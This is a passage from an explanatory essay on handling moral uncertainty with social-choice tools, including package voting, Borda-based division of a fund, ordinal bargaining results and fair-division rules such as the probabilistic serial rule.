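He suggests adopting an exchange rate between the theories, even an arbitrary one, and keeping it fixed. Suppose one unit on T2 is worth k units on T1. If the paper supports T1, T1's favourite has a higher average than the compromise only if 0.6 × 1 is more than 0.4 × 3k, so k must be below 1/2. If the paper supports T2, T2's favourite wins only if k is above 2. No value of k meets both conditions, so she never adopts the policy that is worse on both theories. More generally, a plan with a higher expected value on every theory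 also has a higher average at any fixed rate.

This guarantee doesn't make the rate less arbitrary. She sides with T1 at k = 0.4 and with T2 at k = 3, and she may have no reason to prefer either number. Gustafsson accepts this and concludes that averaging might still be the best approach unless rationality requires people to be certain of one moral theory.

### Voting on packages

The table of plans shows that rankings can sometimes reveal a trade if people rank combinations of choices. A case with no news or changes in credence makes this easier to see. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) discusses Jenny, who has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality and faces two unrelated issues.

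- **Issue P:** she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction, or to help local homeless people.
- **Issue Q:** she can kill one person, or let two die.

Under utilitarianism, it is much better to give the money to reducing extinction risk than to helping homeless people, and slightly better to kill one person than to let two die. Under common-sense morality, it is slightly better to give the money to helping homeless people, and much worse to kill one person than to let two die. The two systems disagree about both choices, but the choice about money matters more under utilitarianism and the choice about killing matters more under common-sense morality.

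If Jenny decides the issues separately, each is a tie. Suppose she breaks the ties by tossing coins, and ends up helping homeless people and killing one person. Each value system then gets its way only on the issue it considers less important, so both would rank the opposite pair of choices higher. The Borda rule selects that better pair if she treats each combination of choices as one option, or package.

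| Package | Points from utilitarianism | Points from common-sense morality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, kill one | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Extinction risk, let two die | 2 | 2 | **4** |
| Homeless people, kill one | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Homeless people, let two die | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The package rankings contain information that the separate rankings lack. If Q mattered more than P on utilitarianism, the middle two packages in its ranking would swap places, but its preferences on each issue would stay the same. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, use a similar pair of rankings to explain why voting on issues one at a time goes wrong.

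The trade wins under the Borda rule even with unequal weights, as long as each system has less than two thirds of the weight. If Jenny decided the issues separately, a system with 51 per cent of the weight would determine both decisions.

With three issues, separate decisions can make everyone worse off even without ties. In an example from Benoît and Kornhauser, three voters elect a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, with two candidates, A and B, for each post. Each voter prefers B for a different post and A for the other two, so the A candidates win every post by two votes to one. But suppose each voter cares most about the post for which she prefers B, and ranks the eight possible teams by that post first. Then all three voters prefer the all-B team to the all-A team, and the all-B team gets 12 Borda points while the all-A team gets 9.

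Benoît and Kornhauser prove that dictatorship is the only issue-by-issue voting method that never selects a package when everyone prefers the same alternative package. The result holds when there are at least three issues, or two issues of which one has three or more options. It assumes that a voter's preference on one issue never depends on what happens on another. It doesn't require voters to count equally, so it also applies to value systems with different weights.

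It leaves out the case of two yes-or-no issues. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver prove in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (2003) that if an odd number of voters count equally, majority voting on each issue never picks a package when another would be better for everyone. The majorities on the two issues must share at least one voter, and she gets everything she wants. With an even number of voters, no rule that counts voters equally and treats both issues the same way can guarantee this. If half the voters want to accept only P and half want to accept only Q, the rule must accept both or reject both. Every voter then loses on one issue, and if that is the issue each cares about more, they would all prefer the opposite outcome.

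### What lotteries add

Package rankings show which of two issues matters more on a value system, but not how much more, so they can hide a trade. If P mattered more than Q on common-sense morality too, the two package rankings would be exact opposites, and all four packages would tie under the Borda rule.

Suppose that, on each system, following its recommendation on P is worth 3 and following its recommendation on Q is worth 2. No arrangement is better for both systems than tossing a coin for each issue, because P is worth 1.5 times as much as Q on both. But if P is instead worth 100 and Q 1 on utilitarianism, a trade can benefit both. Jenny could follow common-sense morality on Q and give utilitarianism a 60 per cent chance of deciding P. Compared with the coin tosses, the expected value rises from 50.5 to 60 on utilitarianism and from 2.5 to 3.2 on common-sense morality.

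The package rankings are the same in both versions, so they can't show whether this trade exists, but rankings of lotteries can. Utilitarianism ranks the proposed lottery above the two coin tosses if P is worth 100 times as much as Q, but below them if the values are 3 and 2. If a value system ranks every lottery over packages and meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, its ranking fixes the ratio between any two differences in value. A method that uses only rankings can therefore have complete information about intensity within each system if the rankings cover lotteries.

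The Borda rule is poorly suited to this information, because there are infinitely many lotteries and it would need an option measure to score them. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead imagine representatives of the theories bargaining with each other. They apply John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the theories' gains compared with having no agreement.

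In Jenny's original case, suppose each system's more important issue is worth 10 and its less important one is worth 1. Without an agreement, she tosses a coin for each issue, which gives each system an expected value of 5.5. The trade is worth 10 to each system, so each gains 4.5, and the product of the gains is 20.25, the highest possible. Multiplying all of one system's numbers by 100 would multiply every product by 100, so the same agreement would still have the highest product.

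This still doesn't allow comparisons between the systems. If their units are equal, the trade has a total value of 20, against 11 for letting one system decide both issues. If a unit on common-sense morality is worth 100 units on utilitarianism, then letting common-sense morality decide both issues is worth 1,100, against 1,010 for the trade. Each system's ranking of lotteries is the same in either case. Jenny can find a trade that is better on both systems using only each system's own ranking, but she needs a common unit to decide when a gain on one system justifies a loss on the other.

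### The cost of ranking packages

With m yes-or-no issues there are 2ᵐ packages, so 17 proposals would give voters 131,072 outcomes to rank, as Özkal-Sanver and Sanver point out. The number of plans grows in the same way when plans depend on new information. Gustafsson's coin-toss case has four possible situations with two options each, which makes 16 plans.

There are shortcuts to ranking every package, but they defeat the purpose of finding trades from rankings alone. If every issue is equally important, a system can rank packages by the number of issues decided as it prefers. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver note that majority voting on each issue then misses no trade that every system would accept, but this is because no system has a minor issue to give up. If the importance of the issues adds up, a system could give each issue a number, so that 17 numbers would replace a ranking of 131,072 packages.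 Those numbers would measure intensity, however, so the method would no longer use only rankings.

Adding an issue to the packages can also change the result on another issue, even when every system agrees about the added one. Suppose one system, with a weight of 60, wants P accepted and another, with a weight of 40, wants it rejected. On its own, P passes. Now add an issue R that both want accepted, and suppose R matters more than P on the heavier system but less on the lighter one. Accepting both gets 60 × 3 + 40 × 1 = 220 points, while accepting R and rejecting P gets 60 × 2 + 40 × 3 = 240, so P fails. The new ranking arguably shows how little P matters on the heavier system, but whoever draws up the list of issues could also add R in order to defeat P.

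Kaczmarek and colleagues propose limiting which decisions are combined, so that a person's options are the plans she can actually decide on at the time. Jenny can decide both of her issues together, but nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life. This limit seems sensible, though it rules out trades that involve decisions a person can't yet foresee.

Such trades can be valuable. In an example from Lloyd, a person splits her credence equally between two theories. She has 100 units of a resource to spend on D or E now, and will have another 100 to spend on E or F later. A unit of D is worth 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, a unit of F is worth 1 on the first and 10 on the second, and a unit of E is worth 2 on both. If she lets each theory direct half of each budget, the result is worth 750 on each theory. If she spends everything on D now and on F later, it is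 worth 1,100 on each. She can make this trade only if she knows about the later choice before she spends the first budget.

Parties sharing a fund can also lie about which issues matter more to them. Suppose a party with a 51 per cent stake cares more about issue P, and one with a 49 per cent stake cares more about issue Q. If both are honest, the Borda rule picks the trade in which each wins its more important issue. But if the larger party pretends to care more about Q, that trade gets only 149 points, while the package in which the larger party wins both issues gets 153.

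## Can Borda scores divide a resource?

Ranking packages of decisions can reveal a trade, but the Borda rule still picks only one package. Parties who share a fund may instead want to divide it among projects, so they need fractions that add up to 1. They can get these from Borda points in two obvious ways. They can fund each project in proportion to its points, or they can treat every possible division of the fund as an option and look for the one with the most points.

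### Funding projects in proportion to their points

*Portioning using ordinal preferences* (Airiau, Aziz and colleagues, 2023) calls the first method Proportional Borda. Suppose three projects, A, B and C, have the same rankings and weights as the three verdicts in Julia's murder trial. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, the projects get 70, 134 and 96 points out of 300. The table shows the resulting shares and those from other sets of equally spaced points.

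| Points for each place | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 23% | 45% | 32% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 28% | 39% | 33% |
| 12, 11, 10 | 32% | 34% | 33% |
| 2, 0, −2 (the full Borda score) | – | – | – |

The rankings, the weights and the order of the projects are the same in every row, and only the zero point changes. The full Borda score gives no shares, because its totals of −60, 68 and −8 add up to zero. The effect is even larger with only two options. *Decision Making with Argumentation Graphs* (2019) notes that a voter's second choice then gets a third of her points if scoring starts at 1, but none if it starts at 0.

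The choice of zero point doesn't affect which option wins under the Borda rule, because the winner depends only on the differences between totals. But proportional funding uses the ratios between totals, which are meaningful only if the zero point is not arbitrary.

Fixing the score for last place at zero, as Airiau and colleagues usually do, makes the shares depend on which project comes last. If we add a fourth project that every value system ranks at the bottom, A, B and C each gain a point on every ranking. Their shares become 28, 39 and 33 per cent, as in the second row, although the new project gets no money.

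The number of projects also limits how much any of them can get. If there are m projects and last place scores zero, a project that everyone ranks first gets only 2/m of the fund. Its share is two thirds with three projects and a fifth with ten, and the rest goes to projects that everyone ranks lower.

Airiau and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which five employees divide their company's donations among charities a to e. Three of them rank the charities a, b, c, d, e; one ranks them e, b, c, d, a; and one ranks them c, a, e, d, b. The charities get 15, 12, 12, 5 and 6 points, so d receives 10 per cent of the money. Yet all five employees rank c above d and would rather see d's money go to c.

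They could avoid this waste if they scored each division of the money by the average points of the charities it funds. But then the best division always gives everything to the charity with the most points, because moving a dollar there from any other charity raises the average. In the example, charity a gets the whole donation, although one employee ranks it last.

A more basic problem is that a ranking doesn't show how someone wants a resource divided. *Settling the Score* (2023) compares two people planning a conference. One wants to spend 75 per cent of the time on research talks, 15 per cent on panels and 10 per cent on social events, while the other wants a split of 40, 35 and 25. Their rankings are identical, so if either decided alone, Proportional Borda would give talks 67 per cent of the time, panels 33 per cent and social events nothing, which neither wants.

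### A lottery with the same numbers

The same percentages can serve as probabilities. Heckelman (2003), in *Probabilistic Borda rule voting*, studies a lottery in which each option's chance of winning is its share of the total Borda points. He finds that this lottery removes the incentive to vote tactically when the list of options is fixed.

Burying a strong rival can help a party under the ordinary Borda rule, but it no longer helps here, because any chance the rival loses goes to the options that move up, which the party likes even less. The same is true of money, provided that each extra dollar given to a project is worth the same to the party. This is an advantage over the ordinary rule when parties might lie about their rankings.

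But Heckelman also finds a stronger incentive to add new options. In an earlier example, a value system with a weight of 60 preferred x to y and one with a weight of 40 preferred y to x. With only those two options, x gets 60 per cent of the points. After someone adds z, a slightly worse version of y, the totals are 120 points for x, 140 for y and 40 for z. x's share falls to 40 per cent, and y and z together get the other 60.

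### Shares for projects or for parties?

Even if we could settle the zero point, the scores would give shares to projects, and parties who want to divide control of a fund need shares for themselves. In the example based on Julia's case, the value system with the most weight has 35 per cent, but its favourite project gets 23 per cent of the money. The favourite of the system with 34 per cent gets 45 per cent, because the other systems rank it no lower than second, while they rank the first system's favourite last. A party's control over its own share shouldn't depend on whether the others like its plans.

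One way round this is to make the options "the whole fund goes to party 1", "the whole fund goes to party 2" and so on. Suppose three parties have weights of 50, 30 and 20, and each is indifferent between the other two getting the fund. If an option scores one point for each option ranked below it, each party gives 2 points to itself and none to the others, so the shares are exactly 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If an option also scores half a point for each tie, the shares are about 42, 32 and 27 per cent.

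The simple count is the version that gives the appealing result, but MacAskill and colleagues reject it because of how it handles ties. The result also has little to do with the Borda rule, since in this case the simple count only counts first places.

### What a budget tool does

The Moral Parliament Tool, built by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is a calculator that lets donors try out several ways of handling moral uncertainty. Users choose how many delegates each moral outlook gets in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates then decide how to spend a budget on hypothetical charitable projects.

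Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains that the tool calculates Borda scores only for single projects and gives the whole budget to the winner rather than dividing it. The tool does the same with ranked-choice (instant-runoff) voting. In a separate application of the tool, shrimp won a Borda vote on which group of beneficiaries to support.

The tool's methods for splitting the budget don't rely on rankings of projects. One gives each outlook a share in proportion to its number of delegates. Others, such as its version of approval voting, use numerical estimates of how much each outlook values each possible allocation. In approval voting, a delegate by default approves of any allocation worth at least 80 per cent as much to her as her ideal one.

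Rethink Priorities limited the Borda rule to single projects because comparing every pair of allocations would be extremely complex computationally. With nine projects and steps of 10 per cent, there are 43,758 allocations and nearly a billion pairs. But sorting each outlook's list of allocations gives the same scores with much less work, and interpreting those scores is a harder problem than computing them.

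### Ranking divisions with two value systems

To apply the Borda rule to divisions of a resource, we need to know how each value system ranks them. The simplest assumption is that each ranks divisions by the size of its own share, largest first, and is indifferent to how the others split the rest. This section applies MacAskill and colleagues' definition of the Borda score under that assumption.

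With two value systems, one system's gain is always the other's loss, so they rank the divisions in opposite orders. If their weights are equal, every division ties, as Cancellation requires. The Borda rule therefore can't favour an equal split over giving everything to one side.

If the weights are 60 and 40, the heavier system gets everything. Suppose a $100 million fund can be divided in steps of $10 million, which makes 11 possible divisions. Giving everything to the heavier system scores 60 × 10 = 600 points. An equal split scores 60 × 5 + 40 × 5 = 500, and giving everything to the lighter system scores 400. With weights of 51 and 49, the totals are 510, 500 and 490, so the heavier system still gets the whole fund.

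An option measure, which gives each option a size, doesn't help. Let F(s) be the total size of the divisions that give the heavier system less than s. If no single division has any size of its own, that system's Borda score is F(s) − (1 − F(s)), or 2F(s) − 1, and the other system's is the same number with the opposite sign. The weighted total is therefore

(0.6 − 0.4) × (2F(s) − 1)

This rises with s as long as every range of shares has some size, so the best division always has s = 1, even if we give almost all the size to divisions near 60–40.

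### Three value systems

With three systems, the result is very different. We can picture the divisions as points in an equilateral triangle. At each corner, one system gets the whole fund, and at the centre, each gets a third. The most obvious measure is uniform, so the size of any set of divisions is the fraction of the triangle's area it covers.

The divisions that give a system at least s form a smaller triangle at its corner, with sides 1 − s times as long. Its area is therefore (1 − s)² of the whole. Everything else, with a size of 1 − (1 − s)², ranks lower on that system. Its Borda score is the size below minus the size above, which is 1 − 2(1 − s)². Maximising the weighted total of these scores is the same as maximising

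w₁[1 − (1 − s₁)²] + w₂[1 − (1 − s₂)²] + w₃[1 − (1 − s₃)²]

where the three shares add up to 1.

At the best division, moving a dollar from one system to another can't raise the total, so w(1 − s) must be the same for every system that gets something. If the weights are equal, the shares are equal too.

If the weights are 50, 30 and 20, the three values of 1 − s must be in the ratio 1/50 : 1/30 : 1/20, which is 6 : 10 : 15. They must also add up to 2, so they are 12/31, 20/31 and 30/31. The shares are therefore 19/31, 11/31 and 1/31, or about 61, 35 and 3 per cent. The party with a 20 per cent stake gets about $3.2 million of a $100 million fund.

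That party could also get nothing. If the weights are 40, 40 and 20, the best division is 50, 50 and 0. The party's stake hasn't changed, but it loses its last $3.2 million because the other two parties are now equally matched.

A party with most of the weight no longer takes everything, because the triangle contains many more divisions that give a party a small share than a large one. A party's first $10 million moves it past 19 per cent of all the divisions, while going from $80 million to $90 million moves it past only 3 per cent. Early dollars therefore count for more in the formula than later ones, as if money had diminishing returns.

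But the parties' rankings don't imply diminishing returns. Each party only prefers more money to less, as in the two-party case. Tarsney's complaint that Borda points are a hidden measure of intensity fully applies here, since the supposed diminishing returns come entirely from the shape of a triangle.

### Adding a recipient who gets nothing

The same effect occurs in the earlier case of two parties with weights of 60 and 40. Suppose we add the option of giving money to an outside charity that neither party values. The charity has no weight and gets nothing, because both parties would do better if they split its share between them. But adding this option expands the set of possible divisions from a line to a triangle, and under the uniform measure the best division changes from 100–0 to 60–40.

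Adding more such charities changes the result again. With n possible recipients in total, the divisions that give a party at least s have size (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹. For n of three or more, the ratio of the two parties' shares is then (60/40)^(1/(n − 2)).

| Outside charities on the list | Share of the party with 60 | Share of the party with 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
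| 10 | 51% | 49% |

There is no reason to list exactly one charity that nobody wants to fund, even though the proportional split this produces in the second row looks attractive. The smaller party would do best to list as many such charities as possible.

The party with a weight of 40 could also gain by splitting into two parties with weights of 20, each ranking divisions by its own share. The three shares would then be about 71, 14 and 14 per cent, so the two halves together would get 29 per cent, whereas the undivided party got nothing. A morally uncertain person could do the same by accident, by distinguishing two versions of a theory and giving each its own budget. Splitting a value system normally makes no difference under the Borda rule, because both halves submit the same ranking. Here their rankings differ because each half wants the money for itself.

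### Other measures, other shares

The uniform measure treats equal areas of the triangle as equal in size. Other measures are possible, and they give different shares.

Suppose we give lopsided divisions extra size, so that the divisions giving a party less than a share s have a total size of √s. (We get this measure by picking a random point on a sphere of radius 1 and using the squares of its three coordinates as the shares.) The Borda rule then maximises the weighted sum of the square roots of the shares, so each party's share is proportional to the square of its weight. Weights of 50, 30 and 20 give shares in the ratio 25 : 9 : 4.

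We could also describe a division in two steps, first one party's share and then how the other two split the remainder. It would be natural to treat every value at each step as equally likely. The divisions that give the first party less than s then have a size of s. For each of the other two parties, the corresponding size is s − s ln s, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows the winning division for each measure.

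| Measure | Party with 50 | Party with 30 | Party with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the triangle | 61.3% | 35.5% | 3.2% |
| Extra size for lopsided divisions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Two steps, largest party first | 72.9% | 18.9% | 8.2% |
| Two steps, smallest party first | 58.8% | 41.2% | 0% |

The parties' rankings and weights are the same throughout. With the two-step measures, parties with equal weights get unequal shares. Whichever party comes first gets 26 per cent and the others get 37 per cent each, which is a good reason to reject those measures for parties with equal claims. The first two measures both treat the parties alike, but the smallest party gets more than three times as much under the second as under the first.

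With three parties, no measure that spreads size smoothly over the divisions can make each party's share match its weight for every set of weights. At the best division, each party's weight times the density of the measure at its share must be equal for all parties. If shares always equalled weights, the density at a share of s would therefore have to be proportional to 1/s. The total size of the divisions near s = 0 would then be infinite, but an option measure must total 1.

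### Counting divisions that can't exist

One earlier extension of the Borda rule does lead to proportional shares for three parties, but only under odd assumptions. In *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*, Feld and Grofman (1988) consider voters who each have an ideal point and prefer options closer to it. They score each option by measuring the area of the options that each voter prefers to it and adding up these areas, and the option with the lowest total wins. They prove that if every point in a plane is available, the winner is the average of the voters' ideal points.

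Each party's ideal division gives it the whole resource. Averaging these divisions using the parties' weights gives shares of exactly 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

But this requires the parties to rank divisions by their distance from a corner, not by their own share. A party with 40 per cent of the fund would have to prefer that its rivals get 30 per cent each rather than 60 and 0, even if it doesn't care what they do with the money. The calculation also has to count points outside the triangle, where at least one party's share is negative.

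The match with the weights also depends on having three parties. With two, the possible divisions lie on a line, the winning division is the median ideal point, and the heavier party again takes everything. With four, the divisions fill a three-dimensional space, and the rule minimises the weighted sum of cubed distances instead of squared ones. The ratio of a heavier party's share to a lighter party's is then smaller than the ratio of their weights.

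Feld and Grofman observe that leaving out part of the space of possible options can change the winner, and that people can easily manipulate the rule by adding or removing options. They conclude that the rule suits only cases where the options are not in doubt. A list of three job applicants meets that condition, but the possible divisions of a fund don't, because someone must first decide who counts as a possible recipient and how much weight to give each range of divisions.

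## Can any ranking-only rule set the shares?

The Borda rule gave different shares for each way of measuring the possible divisions, and it could give nothing to a party with a 20 per cent stake. Another ranking-only rule might do better. Bargaining theorists have studied this question since 1969, when the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that no rule based on rankings alone can select a compromise between two parties.

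### Two parties and one fund

Suppose two parties can split a fund and will get nothing if they fail to agree. Each party's score is its share of the fund, u for party 1 and v for party 2, so u + v = 1 whenever they use the whole fund.

If each party only ranks the divisions, these scores are one of many ways to represent the rankings. We can replace u with u² and v with 1 − (1 − v)² without changing either ranking, because each new score rises whenever the old one does.

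| Party 1's share | u | v | New score for party 1 | New score for party 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 71% | 0.71 | 0.29 | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new scores also add up to 1, and both are still zero if the parties don't agree. A rule that takes only scores therefore gets the same input as before and must return the same pair of scores. Suppose it returns ½ and ½. On the old scores that is an equal split, but on the new ones party 1 gets 71 per cent of the fund. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a ranking-only rule should have chosen the same division. Unequal weights don't help, because a rule that returned 0.6 and 0.4 would give party 1 a share of 60 per cent on the old scores and 77 per cent on the new ones.

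The change of scores moves every compromise. As Safra and Samet explain in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, only four outcomes remain unchanged: party 1 takes everything, party 2 takes everything, neither gets anything, or each gets the whole fund. The last is impossible, and of the other three only the first two are efficient, each making one party a dictator.

The proof assumes that the rule can't refer to money. De Clippel (2009) notes that most work on the principles of bargaining, unlike most of economics, describes outcomes only by their utilities. A rule that can also refer to dollars can give each party half the money however the scores change, but then the dollars determine where the middle is rather than the rankings.

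Another option is to limit the possible agreements to a finite list, so that we can count them. Radzvilas (2017) proposes an ordinal solution for such lists in *Relative Benefit Equilibrating Bargaining Solution*. For example, if a $100 million fund can be split only in steps of $10 million, the equal split comes sixth of 11 in both rankings. With uneven steps, some other split would come sixth.

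A third possibility is to let the parties rank lotteries. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, then gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on their attitudes to risk. In an example from Lloyd, one party's theory has 60 per cent of the credence and the other's has 40. If both parties are neutral about risk, the first gets 60 per cent of the money. If the first is so averse to risk that it values its share at the square root of the amount, it gets only about half, because it would accept less to avoid a lottery in which it might get nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why its share should depend on its attitude to risk.

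### A third party makes a difference

Shapley also found that three parties can reach a compromise using rankings alone. The method is to find three divisions, each leaving out a different party, such that every party is indifferent between the two divisions that include it. If the parties are dividing money, the only such divisions are the three in which two parties split it evenly.

Each party gets half the fund in each of its two divisions, but three shares of a half add up to more than the whole fund. We repeat the step, this time holding each party in turn at a half instead of at zero. The other two then split the remaining half and get a quarter each. Holding each party at a quarter gives the others three eighths each, and the sequence 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on converges to a third.

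The trick from the two-party case doesn't work with three parties. Suppose we rescore the parties' shares so that the scores still add up to 1, and a half share scores p for party 1, q for party 2 and r for party 3. Any two parties can split the fund evenly, so p + q, p + r and q + r must all equal 1, which means p, q and r are all ½. With two parties, the only condition is p + q = 1, which ¼ and ¾ also satisfy.

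Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, calls this method the Shapley–Shubik rule and proves that, for three parties, it is the only rule that meets four conditions: it depends only on rankings, leaves no improvement that everyone would accept, treats the parties alike, and makes the same choice when certain other options are removed. Kıbrıs notes that the rule always divides a single good, such as money, equally among three parties.

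With more than three parties, the step can have several answers. Safra and Samet handle this by taking the lowest or the highest value for each party, depending on whether the starting point is feasible. In *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, Samet and Safra (2005) later construct a continuum of solutions that depend only on rankings, waste nothing and treat the parties alike. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining*, also finds infinitely many ordinal rules for three parties. These three conditions alone therefore don't determine how to resolve every dispute.

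If we score each party by its share of the money, the problem is the same for everyone, so any rule that treats the parties alike and wastes nothing must split the fund equally. That is little help to parties with stakes of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, who would get a third each. We could count them as five, three and two parties, each with a tenth of the fund, and the shares would then match the stakes. But we would have chosen those numbers to match the stakes, and the rankings would have had no effect on the size of the shares.

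The solution also stops working if the third party takes its share and leaves. The other two must then divide the rest between themselves, and Shapley's negative result applies again.

### Giving each party a budget

A simpler method is to give each party a share of the fund equal to its weight and let it choose what to fund. Economists call this random dictatorship, because each party's weight can also serve as its chance of making the whole decision. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options and no ties, it is the only way to mix voting with chance that never rewards misreporting and never gives probability to an option that everyone ranks below another. Funding projects in proportion to their Borda points also removes the reward for misreporting, but it wastes money on such options.

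Gibbard's theorem leaves open how likely each party is to be the dictator. Three parties could have chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, or of 98, 1 and 1 per cent. These chances have to be based on something else, such as credences or an agreed entitlement.

Once the weights are given, the method avoids the main problems with applying the Borda rule to divisions. Adding an outside charity that nobody wants to fund makes no difference. Splitting a party in two doesn't change what the halves receive together, and no party's budget depends on whether the others like its plans.

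However, it takes no account of second choices. In the earlier example of five employees choosing among charities, charity b gets nothing, although four of the five rank it second. Airiau and colleagues study methods that also use lower places. These methods assign points to each place in a ranking. Each employee's score for a division of the money is the average of the charities' points, weighted by the share each charity receives, and the methods then combine the five scores. Charity d gets nothing under any of the methods in the table.

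| Method | a | b | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | 60% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Borda points, make the lowest score as high as possible | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Borda points, make the product of the scores as high as possible | 46% | 29% | 26% | 0% |

Airiau and colleagues prove that the product method protects groups as well as individuals. Suppose a group has 40 per cent of the weight. It has grounds for complaint if it could spend 40 per cent of the money in a way that every member prefers to the chosen division, on every set of values that fits their rankings and even if the rest of the money went to their least favourite charities. The product method never gives a group such grounds. The guarantee is fairly weak, because a plan that is better on only some of those sets of values does not give grounds for complaint. Airiau and colleagues report that if one set were enough,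 then except in trivial cases no division would satisfy every group.

With two projects and weights of 60 and 40, the product method gives them 60 and 40 per cent of the money, whereas the Borda rule would give the first project everything. The shares match the weights here because last place earns zero points. If first place earns 2 points and last place 1, the product is highest at 80 and 20. When we set last place at zero, we assume that spending money on a party's least favourite project is no better for that party than leaving the money unspent, and a ranking can't show whether that is true.

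The parties don't need any of these methods if they can say what division they want. *Settling the Score* finds that averaging their proposals does better on fairness than the other rules it considers. One of the two conference planners wanted 75 per cent for talks, 15 for panels and 10 for social events, and the other wanted 40, 35 and 25. Averaging would give 57.5, 25 and 17.5.

### When the resource has different parts

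Rankings are more useful when parts of the resource differ. Suppose two equally weighted value systems share four regions of equal size. One ranks them a, b, c, d and the other a, c, b, d. Giving each system half of every region would be fair, but both would gain if the first traded its half of c for the second's half of b.

The probabilistic serial rule produces this trade. Bogomolnaia and Moulin introduced it in *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (2001) for assigning indivisible objects by lottery, but the same arithmetic works for dividing land. All the systems claim land at the same speed, each from its favourite region that still has some left.

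1. Both systems start with a, and each gets half.
2. The first system then claims all of b while the second claims all of c.
3. Both finish with d, and each gets half.

We don't need to know how much either system prefers b to c. As long as the value of part of a region is proportional to its size, each system does at least as well as it would with half of everything, and neither would rather have the other's land. *Fair assignment of indivisible objects under ordinal preferences* (2013) calls the first guarantee necessary proportionality, meaning that each party does at least as well as it would with an equal share of everything, for every set of values that fits its ranking. Possible proportionality is weaker, requiring this for at least one such set.

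Taking turns in a random order can miss trades of this kind. Basteck's *Fair Solutions to the Random Assignment Problem* gives an example with four people who each receive one object. Two rank the objects a, b, c, d, and the other two rank them b, a, d, c. If they draw lots for who picks first, each has a 5/12 chance of their first choice and a 1/12 chance of their second. The first pair could trade their chances of b for the second pair's chances of a, and their chances of d for the second pair's chances of c. Under the serial rule, each person has a 1/2 chance of their first choice and a 1/2 chance of their third, which is better for all four.

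The speeds determine the sizes of the shares. If the first system has a weight of 60 and the second a weight of 40, it is natural to let them claim land at speeds in that ratio.

| Region | First system, equal speeds | Second system, equal speeds | First system, 60:40 | Second system, 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| b | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| c | 0% | 100% | 20% | 80% |
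| d | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| **Total, in regions** | **2** | **2** | **2.4** | **1.6** |

The first system finishes b while a third of c is left, so it takes part of c as well. The rankings affect which parts of the land it gets, but its total is 60 per cent whatever they are.

The shares also depend on the unit used to measure speed. Suppose the regions produce equal amounts of energy, but b has twice the area of each of the others. If the systems claim energy at equal speeds, the first system still gets all of b. If they claim land at equal speeds, the second finishes c when b is half gone and goes on to take a quarter of b. This assumes that the systems rank an acre of each region in the same order as the regions themselves. If they don't, changing the unit can change the rankings too.

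If the regions can't be divided, some guarantees are impossible. *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information* (2021) proves that even with two parties, no ranking-only rule can guarantee that, whichever good is removed from one party's share, the other won't prefer what is left to its own share. Suppose both parties rank the four regions a, b, c, d. If one party gets a and anything else, the other may value a so highly that it prefers a alone to its whole share. If one party gets only a, it may value all four regions almost equally and prefer any two of the other's three to a.

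### Trading from equal budgets

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a different method in 1979. Everyone gets the same amount of token money, and prices adjust until people want to buy exactly what is available. A ranking isn't enough to run this market, because someone who prefers a to b may still buy b if a costs twice as much, depending on how strong the preference is. Basteck notes that the strengths of preference could come from the participants or from a planner's own value judgement.

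Basteck points out that the serial rule and the token market both, in effect, start from an equal division and then make trades. They differ over who benefits from the trades, and fairness standards based on rankings can conflict on this point. Basteck considers four people who rank four objects. We can treat the people as parties with equal stakes and the objects as regions. Their rankings are as follows.

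| Party | Ranking | Under the serial rule | If parties 2, 3 and 4 leave together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 33% of a, 22% of b, 26% of c, 19% of d | – |
| 2 | b, a, c, d | 56% of b, 26% of c, 19% of d | 59% of b, 26% of c, 15% of d |
| 3 | a, c, b, d | 33% of a, 48% of c, 19% of d | 34% of a, 49% of c, 17% of d |
| 4 | a, b, d, c | 33% of a, 22% of b, 44% of d | 41% of a, 16% of b, 43% of d |

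No party envies another under the serial rule. But parties 2, 3 and 4 are together entitled to three quarters of every region, and if they left with that and divided it as in the last column, each would do better, whatever values lie behind its ranking. They do worse under the serial rule because preventing envy requires giving party 1 a large share of the gains from trade. Basteck proves that no method can always prevent envy and always avoid giving a group a reason to leave. Basteck's proposed alternative gives no group a reason to leave and never makes anyone worse off than an equal share of everything would, but it allows some envy.

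Satisfaction can also be measured using physical holdings. *The Proportional Ordinal Shapley Solution for Pure Exchange Economies* (2022) describes a way of sharing the gains from trade that stays the same under any rescoring that preserves rankings. The method measures each agent's contribution in multiples of the goods that agent starts with, so it needs an initial distribution of goods to determine how much each agent gains.

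### Shares as property

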